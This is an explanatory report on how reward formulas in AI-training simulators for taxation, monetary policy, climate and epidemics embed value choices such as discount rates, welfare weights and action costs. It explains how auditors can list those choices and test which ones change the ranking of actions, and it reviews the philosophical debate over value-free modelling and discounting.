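# Value choices inside economic, climate and epidemic simulators used to train AI

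## How a simulator comes to score an AI's outputs

Some AI systems learn to make economic, climate or public-health decisions by practising on a simulator, a computer model that predicts the effects of an action. For example, governments would not let a partly trained AI try out thousands of tax codes on their citizens, so researchers let it try them on a model of the economy. Along with its prediction, the simulator returns a score for how good the outcome was, and training makes the AI more likely to choose actions that score higher.

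Someone had to decide how to compute the score. The formula may have to weigh higher incomes now against less warming later, or restaurant closures against hospital admissions. Such assumptions are value choices because they determine what matters and how much, which evidence alone cannot settle. They are written into the code, sometimes as a single parameter carried over from an older model, and they shape the trained system even if no one ever discussed them.

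### One turn of the loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues compared nine algorithms for setting the American policy interest rate. The AI receives inflation, unemployment, the current rate, and the gap between actual output and what the economy can sustain, then picks a step up or down in the rate. A statistical model fitted to quarterly data from 1955 to 2025 computes the next quarter, and the reward penalises the squared distance of inflation from 2% and of unemployment from 4.5%.

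As an invented example, suppose the two squared gaps count equally. A mild rate rise leads to 3% inflation and 5% unemployment, for a reward of −(1² + 0.5²) = −1.25. A harsh rise leads to 2.5% inflation and 6% unemployment, for a reward of −(0.5² + 1.5²) = −2.5. Training adjusts the AI's internal numbers (its weights, if it is a neural network) to make the mild rise more likely in states like this one. If the squared inflation gap instead counts three times as much, the rewards become −3.25 and −3.0, and the same training procedure makes the harsh rise more likely. Seventy years of data can help predict the two outcomes, but they cannot establish whether three is a better multiplier than one.

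Because a rate change may take several quarters to work, the algorithm adds up rewards over many steps. It multiplies each later reward by a higher power of the training discount factor, γ, which is usually a little below 1. After many rounds, the algorithm produces a trained policy, a rule that maps states to actions. The word "policy" causes confusion in this field, and *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes a footnote to distinguish an agent's policy from a government's. This report calls the first a "trained policy" and the second a "public policy".

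The action can take other forms. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a network to set the tax rate for each of several fixed income brackets. In *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025) had twelve regional agents choose an emissions cut and a savings rate for every simulated year from 2015 to 2300. The state can matter less than the loop suggests. When Gasztowtt and colleagues blanked out everything the AI Economist's tax network could observe, its performance did not change, so a fixed tax schedule apparently did as well in that small economy as one that responded to events.

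### Four families of simulator

Integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine a model of the economy with a model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and a "damage function" converts the warming into lost output, so cutting emissions costs money early and saves it later. William Nordhaus's DICE treats the world as one region, while the related RICE model has twelve and a recent version, RICE50+, has 57. Biswas and colleagues note that the US government has used DICE to calculate the social cost of carbon, which is the benefit to society of emitting less CO₂. DICE and RICE also include an objective to maximise, whereas the more detailed "process-based" IAMs mostly simulate what a given measure would do, sector by sector.

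Central banks use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models to study how shocks and interventions affect the economy. In these models, households and firms plan ahead, random shocks arrive, and prices adjust until markets clear. *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) traces the models to an objection Robert Lucas raised in 1976. He argued that people change their behaviour when public policy changes, so a statistical pattern observed under the old policy may fail just when a government relies on it. Modellers responded by deriving behaviour from preferences and constraints.

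Agent-based models simulate individuals who each follow their own rules, and get totals by adding up what those individuals do rather than by solving for an equilibrium. Rawat describes one with 1,000 worker households, 120 firms and a bank. Modellers can write the rules by hand or let the simulated people learn them, as Zheng and colleagues did with populations of four and ten.

Epidemic models follow people through stages of infection. The standard simple version, SEIR, divides people into susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups. Restrictions slow the flow out of the susceptible group. *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* (Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan, 2026) used this version alongside a variant in which the public reacts to perceived risk. *EpiWorld* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-written equations with a neural network trained on real and simulated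 outbreaks.

### Dynamics and score

All four families contain dynamics, which predict the next state. Reinforcement learning adds a score for that state. In Rawat's account, a "model" in this field consists of both: a probability law for the next state given the current state and action, P(s′|s,a), and a reward function, r(s,a).

Researchers can test a simulator's dynamics against real events. Mi and colleagues report that their simulator's one-year forecasts of American output, consumption and capital for 2024 all fell within 0.8% of the observed values. No comparable test exists for a score, which would be just as contestable even if the forecasts were perfect. The choice of score can also affect which policies an AI chooses. When the goal was GDP, a language model that consulted the same simulator generally chose lower and less progressive income taxes than it chose unaided, but when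 the goal was social welfare, it chose higher and more progressive ones.

Forecasting and scoring are harder to separate in code than on paper, because the same preferences can appear in both. A household's impatience is a fact about behaviour when it is used to predict how much the household saves, and researchers can calibrate it to data. When the same number is copied into the score, it becomes a claim about how much later wellbeing ought to count. In the AI Economist, when the planner's goal is an average of utilities, one parameter affects both how hard the simulated workers work and how much the planner gains from moving money between them. An auditor who varies this parameter changes both the forecast and the score, so the resulting difference can't be attributed entirely to ethics.

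### The general welfare formula

A social welfare function turns everyone's outcomes over time into one number. Most of those in economic and climate simulators are versions of this one:

$$W=\sum_{t}\sum_{i}\frac{w_{i,t}\,u(c_{i,t})}{(1+\rho)^{t}},\qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}\quad(\text{or }\ln c\text{ when }\eta=1)$$

Here t counts periods from the present, and i indexes people, or regions if the model is coarse. Consumption, c, is what person i gets to use in period t, and u converts it into wellbeing. The other three symbols represent the value choices.

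- **Curvature, η**, sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. One more dollar adds c^(−η) to wellbeing. With η = 1, a dollar is worth ten times as much to someone living on $5,000 as to someone living on $50,000; with η = 2, a hundred times as much; with η = 0, exactly the same.
- **The welfare weight, w**, multiplies one person's or region's wellbeing directly, over and above anything curvature does. It has nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.
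- **Pure time preference, ρ**, shrinks wellbeing merely because it comes later. At 1% a year, wellbeing a century from now counts for 37% of the same wellbeing today; at 3%, for about 5%.

Published rewards often have to be rewritten to match this form. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduces RICE-N, a climate simulator built from RICE. In RICE-N, a region's reward is its population times the utility of its average consumption. Population is therefore the welfare weight, and the discount factor γ takes the place of 1/(1+ρ). Where a formula already discounts by ρ, a γ below 1 discounts a second time. Each region maximises only its own total, so the reward doesn't specify how to trade one region's welfare against another's.

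Scoring outcomes by total income is a fairly extreme ethical position, though it can look free of ethics. It is the formula with η = 0 and every weight equal to one, so a dollar counts the same whoever receives it.

Some scores don't use the formula. The interest-rate example penalises missed targets and leaves out consumption. Biswas and colleagues return two numbers, total output and the inverse of global temperature, and don't set the trade-off between them until a later step. Training may also use a transformed version of the welfare number. Zheng and colleagues reward the planner for the change in welfare since the previous step. Without discounting, those changes add up to welfare at the end of the run minus welfare at the start, so welfare at the steps in between doesn't affect the total.

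### Training, choosing and ranking

"The simulator scored the AI" can describe three different arrangements, and people often run them together.

Training uses the score to update the AI's weights, as in the tax and climate systems above. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) propose training a small language model this way in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, but their tables of training results are still blank.

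In run-time choice, the AI proposes options, the simulator projects their outcomes, and the score helps decide which one to adopt. The AI's weights don't change. Mi and colleagues use a language model this way, as do Memon and colleagues. Gasztowtt and colleagues use a similar method, adding each past action and its payoff to the model's prompt so that later proposals improve without any change to the weights.

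Ranking uses the score to compare finished systems. *CoffeeBench* (2026) has eight language models each run a coffee roaster for 90 simulated days and scores them by net income. The test involves no public policy, but a policy simulator can rank systems the same way.

| Work | What the AI sets | What earns a good score | What the score does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Income-tax rates | Social welfare | Updates weights |
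| Zhang and colleagues | Emissions cuts, savings, trade | A region's utility from consumption | Updates weights |
| Biswas and colleagues | Emissions cuts, savings | Lower temperature, higher output | Updates weights |
| Dubey and colleagues | Monetary and fiscal levers | Closeness to economic targets | Updates weights (planned) |
| Mi and colleagues | Tax and pension rules | GDP, welfare or pension savings | Picks among proposals |
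| Memon and colleagues | Epidemic measures | Fewer hospitalisations | Picks among proposals; feeds stored lessons |
| Gasztowtt and colleagues | Taxes or incentives | Simulated agents' total reward | Goes into the next prompt |
| *AI Agents as Policymakers in Simulated Epidemics* | Restrictions | Fewer cases, better forecasts | Compares finished set-ups |
| *CoffeeBench* | A firm's trades and prices | Net income | Ranks finished models |

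One project can use different scores to train agents and to rank results. Zhang and colleagues train regional agents with a score based on consumption. They then rank the negotiation rules submitted by competitors with a second score, based on climate and economic results, which involves its own value choices.

How the score is used determines where an auditor needs to look. If it only picks among proposals, replacing it changes the next decision, though the old score may still affect that decision through stored prompts or notes. If the score was used to update the model's weights, replacing it has no effect until someone retrains the model. If it ranks systems, it acts more slowly, through people who may deploy or keep developing the top system. These uses can overlap. When a developer trains the next model on the winning proposals, the score that picked them also affects that model's weights.

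Most of these systems are research prototypes, and their makers generally say so. Zheng and colleagues warn that their conclusions are not meant for any specific real economy. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a "proof of concept" and declines to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten, Li and colleagues present a tax planner and 100 simulated agents, all running on one small language model, as a test bed for use long before deployment. Memon and colleagues want officials to keep the final decision. These warnings limit how the outputs should be used, but they do not make the scores neutral. Zhang and colleagues, for example, disclaim any value statement about social welfare objectives, but their reward still needs a curvature and a discount factor.

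### Three senses of "de facto values"

An auditor will eventually want to know what values a system has in practice, regardless of its documentation. That question can mean at least three things, and evidence that helps answer it in one sense is often weak evidence in the others.

On the narrowest reading, a trained policy's implied values are the value choices that would make its decisions inside the simulator the best ones. They need not match the written score. For example, training can stop short of the optimum. Rawat writes that for most of the macroeconomic systems he reviews, convergence means that training stopped changing the policy, with no proof that it reached the model's equilibrium. The available actions can also be too coarse to show a policy's values precisely. Biswas and colleagues' agents choose emissions cuts in steps of ten percentage points, so an agent for which 34%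 would be ideal must choose 30% or 40%, and an observer could mistake the rounding for a preference.

A second reading concerns deployment, where the dynamics differ from those the system trained on. The nearest published evidence comes from moving systems between simulators. Rawat reports that Hinterlang and Taenzer trained interest-rate rules on a model of the US economy and ran them in eleven DSGE models, where inflation and output varied less than under standard benchmark rules. Transfer can also fail when the goal stays the same. Lessons that EpiWorld stored from the Omicron wave made outcomes 12.1% worse in a simulated first wave. So odd behaviour after deployment may result from a wrong forecast and be no evidence about values. Good performance in a new setting is also compatible with value choices that nobody would endorse.

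On the broadest reading, the question is what a general-purpose model comes to favour in unrelated tasks. For example, a language model trained in a simulator that heavily discounts the future might later give more short-sighted advice about someone's pension. This question barely applies to a network that outputs only seven tax rates, and choosing outputs at run time cannot produce the effect while the weights stay fixed. It does apply to the design of Dubey and colleagues, who adapt parameters throughout the language model. However, their planned transfer tests cover other macroeconomic models and historical economic shocks, so even a full set of results would not show whether the model's pension advice changes.

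## Listing the value choices in a simulator and testing which ones change the score

To audit a simulator's score, an auditor first reads the code and lists every assumption about what matters and how much. Then, keeping the dynamics fixed, the auditor changes one assumption at a time and checks whether a different action scores highest. Some assumptions that look alarming may never change the ranking, and it helps to find that out before arguing about them.

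### Where to look

A small climate environment is a convenient first case because its whole score fits in a few lines. In *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning*, Wolf (2022) trained agents on AYS, a model that tracks excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output, and the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Every simulated year, the agent picks one of four actions: do nothing, halve the economy's growth rate, halve the cost of renewables relative to fossil fuels, or do both at once. The model drifts towards either a "green" end state, where output and renewables grow forever, or a "black" one, where output stagnates and the excess carbon stays. The standard reward, which Wolf took from Strnad and colleagues, is the squared distance between the current state and a danger point, where carbon is at its limit, output is at its floor and renewable knowledge is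 zero.

The list should start with what the score measures and what it omits. An omitted outcome has a weight of zero, which is as much a value choice as any other weight. AYS has no people in it, so its reward doesn't depend on who loses work when growth halves. Of the six simulators that Dubey and colleagues connect to a language model, only two include unemployment among their targets. In the other four, doubling unemployment could lower a policy's score only through its effect on variables that do count, such as output.

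Target values come next. The output floor in AYS is $40 trillion a year, roughly what the world produced in 2000, and the model's makers admit this is a rough estimate. The published values for the carbon limit disagree. Wolf's text gives 345 gigatonnes of excess carbon, the formula for the danger point uses 945, and Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, give 600 for the same environment. Only 345 matches the rescaled value of 0.59 that Wolf also prints. An auditor should take such numbers from the code that ran, since the write-up may have them wrong.

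Weights are harder to notice when they come from the choice of units than when they are written as multipliers. AYS rescales each variable to lie between 0 and 1, with today's value at 0.5, and the reward adds up the squared distances of the three rescaled variables from their danger points, with no explicit weights. The danger points are 0.59 for carbon, 0.37 for output and 0 for renewable knowledge, so today's state earns 0.09² + 0.13² + 0.5² = 0.275. Renewable knowledge supplies 0.25 of this, so at the start of a run it contributes ten times as much reward as carbon and output together.

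Every simulation has to stop somewhere, and the time horizon and terminal value determine what everything after that is worth. Wolf's runs end near either end state, at which point the agent receives an estimate of all the discounted reward still to come. For a constant reward r, that sum is r/(1−γ), or 100r at Wolf's training discount factor of 0.99 and 20r at 0.95. Without the payment, a policy that reached the green state quickly could earn less than one that dawdled. (How fast the future should shrink is a dispute of its own, which the next section takes up.)

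The allowed actions limit which values a policy can express. AYS has no actions for carbon removal, adaptation or compensation, so a trained policy that chooses slower growth may only be choosing the least bad of the few options available.

Hard constraints are often written as "if" statements, which people don't usually think of as ethical choices. In AYS, a run that crosses the carbon limit or the output floor ends immediately and loses all later reward. Such runs scored between 15 and 80 points in total, compared with 400 to 750 for runs that reached the green state. Exceeding the carbon limit by one gigatonne ends the run just as exceeding it by a hundred does, and no gain in output can make up for it.

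The last two places to look for value choices are action costs and any scaling or clipping applied to the raw outcome before the learner receives it as a reward. Action costs penalise an intervention regardless of its effects, so they favour the status quo. Clipping can change how the system treats risk, which a later section covers.

### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose inflation is 6% against a target of 2%, and output is 1% below what the economy can sustain. The gaps are (4, −1). A rate rise would lower inflation to 5% and push output to 2% below potential, making the gaps (3, −2). The score is a loss, so lower is better:

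$$L=(\text{inflation gap})^2+w\,(\text{output gap})^2$$

With w = 1, the rate rise cuts the loss from 17 to 13. With w = 3, it increases the loss from 19 to 21, so leaving the rate alone ranks first. The two options tie at w = 7/3, the solution of 16 + w = 9 + 4w.

That break-even value is more useful than saying the score is "sensitive to w". People who would set w at 0.5 or 1.5 agree about this rate rise, while someone who would set it at 3 disagrees with them. The auditor can then ask whether anyone seriously defends a weight above 7/3, which is a much narrower question than what the right weight is.

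A change can also matter without changing the ranking. At w = 2 the rise still ranks first, 17 to 18, but its lead has shrunk from 4 points to 1, so a 2-point penalty for acting would now reverse the choice.

Changing one thing at a time can miss combinations that flip the ranking. With w = 1 and a 2% inflation target, the rise wins. It still wins if the auditor only doubles w. It also wins if the auditor only moves the target to 3%, which changes the gaps to (3, −1) for leaving the rate alone and (2, −2) for the rise, with losses of 10 and 8. If the auditor makes both changes, the losses become 11 and 12, so leaving the rate alone wins. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, but the auditor can at least test pairs of the choices that came closest to flipping the ranking.

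The comparison is fair only if both actions start from the same economy and face the same shocks. Dubey and colleagues built an interface that copies a simulator's complete state, including shocks still in progress, so that many actions can start from the same point. Often the auditor doesn't need to rerun the simulator, because the raw outcomes are already in the logs and only the calculation applied to them changes.

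| Location | How to vary it | Does it need new simulator runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes measured | Add an omitted outcome with a small weight | Only if the logs lack that outcome |
| Target values | Move each target within its disputed range | No |
| Weights | Find the break-even value; check the units | No |
| Horizon and terminal value | Shorten or lengthen the run; drop the final payment | Only to lengthen it |
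| Allowed actions | Add or remove an option | Yes, to add one |
| Hard constraints | Move the limit, or turn it into a gradual penalty | Yes, if old runs stopped at the limit |
| Action costs | Set to zero, then double | No |
| Scaling and clipping | Rank actions by the raw loss | No |

If a preference parameter affects both how simulated households behave and how the score is calculated, as in the AI Economist, the auditor has to split it into two copies and vary only the one in the score. Changing the weights also can't make the score reflect an outcome that the simulator doesn't model. For example, AYS doesn't model unemployment, so no coefficient can make its reward respond to it.

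### A language model scored by macroeconomic simulators

Developers commonly train language models with a reward that a second model has learned from people's preferences between answers. Dubey and colleagues replace that learned reward with a simulator's loss. Their 1.5-billion-parameter language model receives the state of a simulated economy and a signal of how economic discourse has shifted, then outputs a policy lever and a magnitude. It does this four times per run, in any of six DSGE simulators. The text around each decision is not directly rewarded.

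The loss adds up squared misses over a forecast of H periods, for each target variable j with its own weight:

$$L_t=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(y_{t+h,j}-y_j^{*})^2$$

The reward then depends on how far the loss has fallen since the previous turn, relative to the loss at the start of the run:

$$\Delta_t=\frac{L_{t-1}-L_t}{\max(|L_0|,1)},\qquad r_t=c\tanh(\Delta_t)-\kappa\lVert u_t\rVert^2-p_{\text{invalid}}-p_{\text{semantic}}$$

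The tanh function compresses any improvement into the range from −1 to 1, and c scales the result. The second term penalises the squared size of the action, u. The paper writes κ as ρ, the usual symbol for pure time preference, so an auditor looking for a discount rate in the formula could easily pick up the wrong number. The third term penalises malformed or out-of-range answers. The last term is an optional penalty applied at the end of a run when economic discourse has been volatile, which comes close to treating turbulent news as bad in itself.

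The earlier rate rise shows how these pieces interact. With w = 1 the loss falls from 17 to 13, so Δ = 4/17 and, with c = 1, the first term is about 0.23. If the action has size 0.5, the action cost is 0.25κ, and doing nothing scores higher for any κ above roughly 0.92. If the run instead starts in a much worse crisis, with a loss of 170, and the action achieves the same 4-point improvement, the first term drops to about 0.024 and doing nothing scores higher even with a κ of 0.1. So although neither looks like much of a value choice when read separately, the action cost and the scaling together discourage a given improvement most where the economy began in the worst shape.

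Another drawback of rewarding improvement since the last turn is that when a shock is fading, the loss falls whatever the model does, so the model is rewarded even if it does nothing. Dubey and colleagues recognise this and plan to compare results with no-action runs from identical starting states, but this comparison is part of their evaluation and does not change the training reward.

With the training results still marked "TBD", the only scores for actions come from a handful that the researchers picked by hand ("hawkish" weights put more emphasis on inflation):

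| Scenario and action | Size | Weights | Loss without action | Loss with action | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, rate cut | 0.05 | Standard | 216 | 219 | −3.0 |
| Recession, rate cut | 0.50 | Standard | 216 | 248 | −32.0 |
| Stagflation, rate rise | 0.05 | Hawkish | 334 | 333 | +1.6 |
| Stagflation, rate rise | 0.50 | Standard | 369 | 378 | −9.6 |
| Cost-push shock, rate rise | 0.25 | Standard | 2,664 | 2,996 | −331.8 |

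Four of the five textbook-looking responses made the score worse. Dubey and colleagues call this a "reward-horizon inversion", in which an action that plausibly stabilises the economy in the long run can score badly when the scoring period is too short. This explanation is reasonable because rate changes take quarters to work. But showing an inversion requires scoring the same action over a short horizon and a long one, and these figures cover only the short one. The planned experiments include a comparison of one step with 4, 8 and 12 quarters.

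The paper also cites the stagflation rows as evidence that the sign of the result depends on the relative weights of inflation and output, but the two rows can't establish this because the action is ten times larger in the second. The claim may well be true, and the worked example above shows how it could happen. But size alone can also reverse the sign of a change in squared loss. If a gap is 1, closing half of it cuts the loss from 1 to 0.25, while a push of 3 overshoots and raises the loss to 4. In the recession rows, where the weights stay the same, a tenfold increase in size made the damage about ten times worse without changing its sign. This is slight evidence against size as the explanation, though it comes from a different scenario. Running the small rise with standard weights and the large one with hawkish weights would settle the question.

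### Retraining climate agents under different rewards

Rescoring logged actions shows which actions a score rewards, but not what training will produce. Finding that out requires changing the reward and training again. Wolf did this in 2022 in AYS, a toy model, using four learning algorithms with three random seeds each. The experiments were small, but they changed only one aspect of the set-up at a time.

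Under the standard reward, the trained policies began with both measures, dropped slower growth when output neared its floor, and later returned to it, even when the danger had passed. Wolf attributes this to slower growth postponing the end of the simulation, which allowed more years of reward despite the terminal reward meant to prevent this.

The first change added a penalty for acting. A year in which the agent used one of the two measures earned only 50% of the usual reward, and a year with both earned 25%. Wolf added the penalty because halving economic growth for years in a row is unrealistic, but the coefficients were, in the thesis's words, "arbitrarily chosen". Because the penalty is a percentage of the reward, it grows as the reward grows. One year of support for renewables reduces the reward by about 0.14 points at today's state and by about 0.87, six times as much, near the green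 state, where the problem is almost solved.

Two of the algorithms, which estimate the value of each action, learned to use both measures early on, then renewables support alone, and then nothing once the model would reach the green state on its own. The other two, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, learned to do nothing from the first year. Wolf attributes this to a lack of exploration, which kept those agents from learning that early costs bring much larger rewards later. Dubey and colleagues warn of the same problem in monetary policy and call it an "inaction ravine". An auditor who had seen only the passive pair might have concluded that the score favours inaction, even though the active pair earned more under the same score.

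For the second change, Wolf replaced the distance with a reward of +1 for reaching the green state, −1 for crossing a boundary, and 0 otherwise. The best algorithm averaged about 0.2 and the others ended near −0.5, although Wolf had not retuned any of them for the new reward. The two value-estimating algorithms followed much the same path as under the action cost, and Wolf concluded that the action cost had introduced no significant bias. That conclusion goes a bit too far, because two rewards that lead to similar behaviour could still share a bias.

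Comparing runs trained on different rewards requires a measure independent of those rewards, because 300 points under one formula and 0.2 under another have no common unit. Wolf used the success rate, the share of training runs that reached the green state. This choice is sensible but also value-laden. It closely resembles the +1/−1 reward, and it counts a policy as fully successful even if it reaches the green state through decades of halved growth.

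The 2023 follow-up by Wolf and colleagues reports that the three rewards produced qualitatively different trained policies. For the value-estimating algorithm DQN, however, the first 50 actions had the same mix under all three rewards, with both measures in 75% of years and renewables support alone in the rest. The mixes differed only after that. So in this toy world, people who disagreed about which reward was right would mostly have been disagreeing about what to do after the first 50 years. The choice of algorithm also mattered a good deal, since one of the four earned the most under the standard reward but underperformed on the other two.

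### Can the dynamics be free of values?

Both steps of the audit assume that someone can change a simulator's value choices while keeping its facts fixed. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether that is possible.

The main argument against treating a simulator's equations as value-free concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses without certainty. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People demand far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. If Rudner is right, a modeller makes an ethical judgment when accepting an equation, before anyone writes a reward.

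*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) argues that scientists should supply probabilities for other people to act on, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. For example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to justify inoculating a pet monkey but too low to justify inoculating a child. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will therefore mislead either the vet or the physician. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can decide according to what is at stake.

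Rudner anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, and so must still decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is sufficient. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but conceded that the difficulty is one of the most serious his view faces. Heather Douglas later made the same point as Rudner, arguing that treating the error in one's own uncertainty estimate as negligible means making a moral judgement about the consequences of that error.

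Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers a more flexible defence. Betz argues that scientists don't need exact probabilities and can instead report ranges, run several models, or make the finding conditional, such as "if you hold these ethical assumptions, this measure is advisable". Betz's example of good practice is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which publishes graded statements of likelihood. A reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, disputes the example, in part because the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

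In *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, Parker reconstructs the following argument by Eric Winsberg. Climate scientists derive probabilities from the spread of results across today's models, which reflects decades of choices about which processes to add and how to simplify them. Social values often settled choices that the evidence left open, for instance when modellers put surface temperature ahead of quantities that few people care about. No one can now work out how each choice affected the final probabilities, so no one can correct for them.

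Parker thinks this overstates the influence of values, for two reasons. First, practical considerations can settle modelling choices just as well as values can. A team may add a process because it already has the code. Second, Winsberg's argument is about precise probabilities, but the limits of current knowledge justify only coarse ones. When the IPCC calls an outcome "likely", it means a probability of at least 66%, and a modest shift in the models' results will often leave that label unchanged.

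The point about coarseness is persuasive for reports that people read, but it doesn't help someone designing a reward, because a learner cannot take "likely" as an input. Suppose two defensible models disagree about the rate rise from the worked example. In the first, the rise reduces the loss from 17 to 13, and in the second it increases the loss to 23. If the first model has probability p, the expected loss is 23 − 10p, so the rise beats inaction only when p is above 0.6. A modeller can honestly report that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8 and leave the central bank to decide. But the training loop needs a single number, and the choice of p within that range determines whether the rise beats inaction, since the expected loss is 18 at p = 0.5 and 15 at p = 0.8.

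Betz writes that the inductive-risk argument would be very strong if scientists had to return plain, unhedged results, and Betz's defence is to deny that they must. An ordinary reward does require such a result. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends Rudner's conclusion by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate results, and a single reward is about as restrictive as such a form can get. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's ideal is achievable where methods add little further uncertainty and where nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the report. Training fits the second condition badly because it pushes a policy towards whatever raises the reward, including actions that the simulator mistakenly scores too high.

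Such a choice need not express anyone's ethics. A developer might set p at 0.65 because that is the midpoint, and Betz notes that a scientist who settled an open question by rolling a die would not obviously be endorsing any value. In an audit, the effect of a choice matters more than the motive. If moving p from 0.65 to 0.55 changes which action scores highest, p belongs on the list, marked separately from weights and targets because better evidence could still narrow its plausible range.

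Jeffrey's division of labour partly survives in training. Developers can publish what the reward would have been under other weights and other models, or have the simulator return several outcomes and leave the trade-off for later, as methods based on Pareto sets do. Dubey and colleagues intend to report results for each simulator separately, along with the worst case, so readers can see where the simulators disagree. But each update to the language model will already have used rewards that settled the disagreement one way.

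## Discounting: how much the future counts

Cutting emissions costs money this decade and prevents losses for centuries, so its score depends heavily on the discount rate, which sets how much less a gain or loss counts for each year it is delayed. In a system trained on a simulator, part of that rate usually comes from ρ and η in the welfare formula. The training algorithm may add further discounting through its discount factor, γ, and the simulation's end date can matter as much as either.

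### The Ramsey rule

In the welfare formula, an extra dollar in year t adds $c_t^{-\eta}$ to wellbeing, and pure time preference then shrinks that by a factor of roughly $e^{-\rho t}$. Suppose consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, so that $c_t=c_0e^{gt}$. Compared with a dollar today, the later dollar is worth

$$e^{-\rho t}\left(\frac{c_t}{c_0}\right)^{-\eta}=e^{-(\rho+\eta g)t}$$

so the discount rate on money is r = ρ + ηg. (This r is an interest rate and has nothing to do with reward.) Economists call the formula the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey's work of 1928. A later dollar counts for less partly because it comes later and partly because whoever gets it will probably be richer.

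With 2% growth, three well-known pairs of values produce very different results. "Stern" refers to the Stern Review, a 2007 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government.

| Source of the values | ρ | η | r | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2016 | 1.5% | 1.45 | 4.4% | $12,000 |
| Mean of a survey of economists | 1.1% | 1.35 | 3.8% | $22,000 |
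| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 2.1% | $122,000 |

Most of the public argument has been about ρ, but η matters too. Replacing only ρ in DICE-2016 with Stern's value raises the $12,000 to about $50,000, and replacing only η raises it to about $30,000.

A higher η makes the future count for less in a growing economy and for more in a shrinking one. If consumption per person shrank by 1% a year, r would be 0.05% with the DICE-2016 values and −0.9% with Stern's, and the same damage would be worth $950,000 and $2.5 million today, respectively. To work out the discount rate in a simulator, an auditor needs the growth rates from its runs as well as its parameters.

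### Market rates or impartiality

Nordhaus and Stern disagree about where ρ and η should come from. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5% and Stern's central rate at 1.4%. Stern's rate is below the 2.1% in the table because he expected slower growth.

Nordhaus picks ρ and η so that r matches the observed return on capital. One reason is opportunity cost. Suppose $100,000 spent on emissions cuts today would prevent $1 million of damage in a century. Invested at 4.5%, the same $100,000 would grow to $9 million, so people a century from now would rather have the money. Nordhaus also thought Stern was imposing a planner's ethics on everyone else, and wrote of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

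The fund argument works only if someone sets the money aside and nobody spends it for a hundred years. It also assumes that money can make up for whatever the warming destroyed. The philosopher John Broome has objected that people's borrowing and lending doesn't reveal what they think future generations are owed. Future generations also have no say in today's interest rates.

Market returns also depend on the asset and the period. Drupp and colleagues cite average real returns since 1900 of about 0.8% on short-term government bills and 1.8% on government bonds. Since 2000 the averages have been −0.5% and 4.8%. A long-run average of 4.5% has to come from riskier investments, whose returns include a premium for bearing the risk.

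Even if everyone agreed on which market return to use, it would determine only the sum ρ + ηg. Nobody could infer ρ, the discount for time alone, without first settling η. With 2% growth, a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 1.45 give 4.4%, but so do a ρ of 0.1% and an η of 2.15. If growth slows to 1%, the first pair gives 2.95% and the second gives 2.25%.

Stern, like Ramsey and several other prominent economists, holds that a person's date of birth has no bearing on how much their wellbeing matters. On this view ρ should be zero, apart from an allowance for the chance that future people never exist. Stern's allowance is 0.1% a year, which implies that humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Anyone who defends a higher ρ as extinction risk has to accept the risk it implies, and 1.5% a year would mean a 78% chance of extinction within a century.

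Kenneth Arrow objected that impartiality places too heavy a burden on the present generation. If capital earns a decent return and every later generation counts fully, people now may have to save a huge share of their income for descendants who will be richer than they are. Defenders of impartiality can reply by raising η, so that gains to rich descendants count for less, but a higher η also raises r and weakens the case for expensive emissions cuts.

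Other critics reject impartiality itself. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, quote one philosopher who thinks people may, and sometimes must, give more weight to "those nearer and dearer to us", and another who says "time itself has no moral significance". One economist favoured some deference to people's own preferences. Such deference is easier to defend when people discount their own old age than when they discount someone else's life.

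When an AI sets savings as well as emissions cuts, a dollar spent on cutting emissions is a dollar not invested in capital. The simulator's dynamics already include this opportunity cost, so the score doesn't need a market rate to account for it. Market-based values of ρ and η make the simulated planner save about as much as real people do, which is a sensible aim for a forecast but a questionable one for a score.

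### What experts recommend

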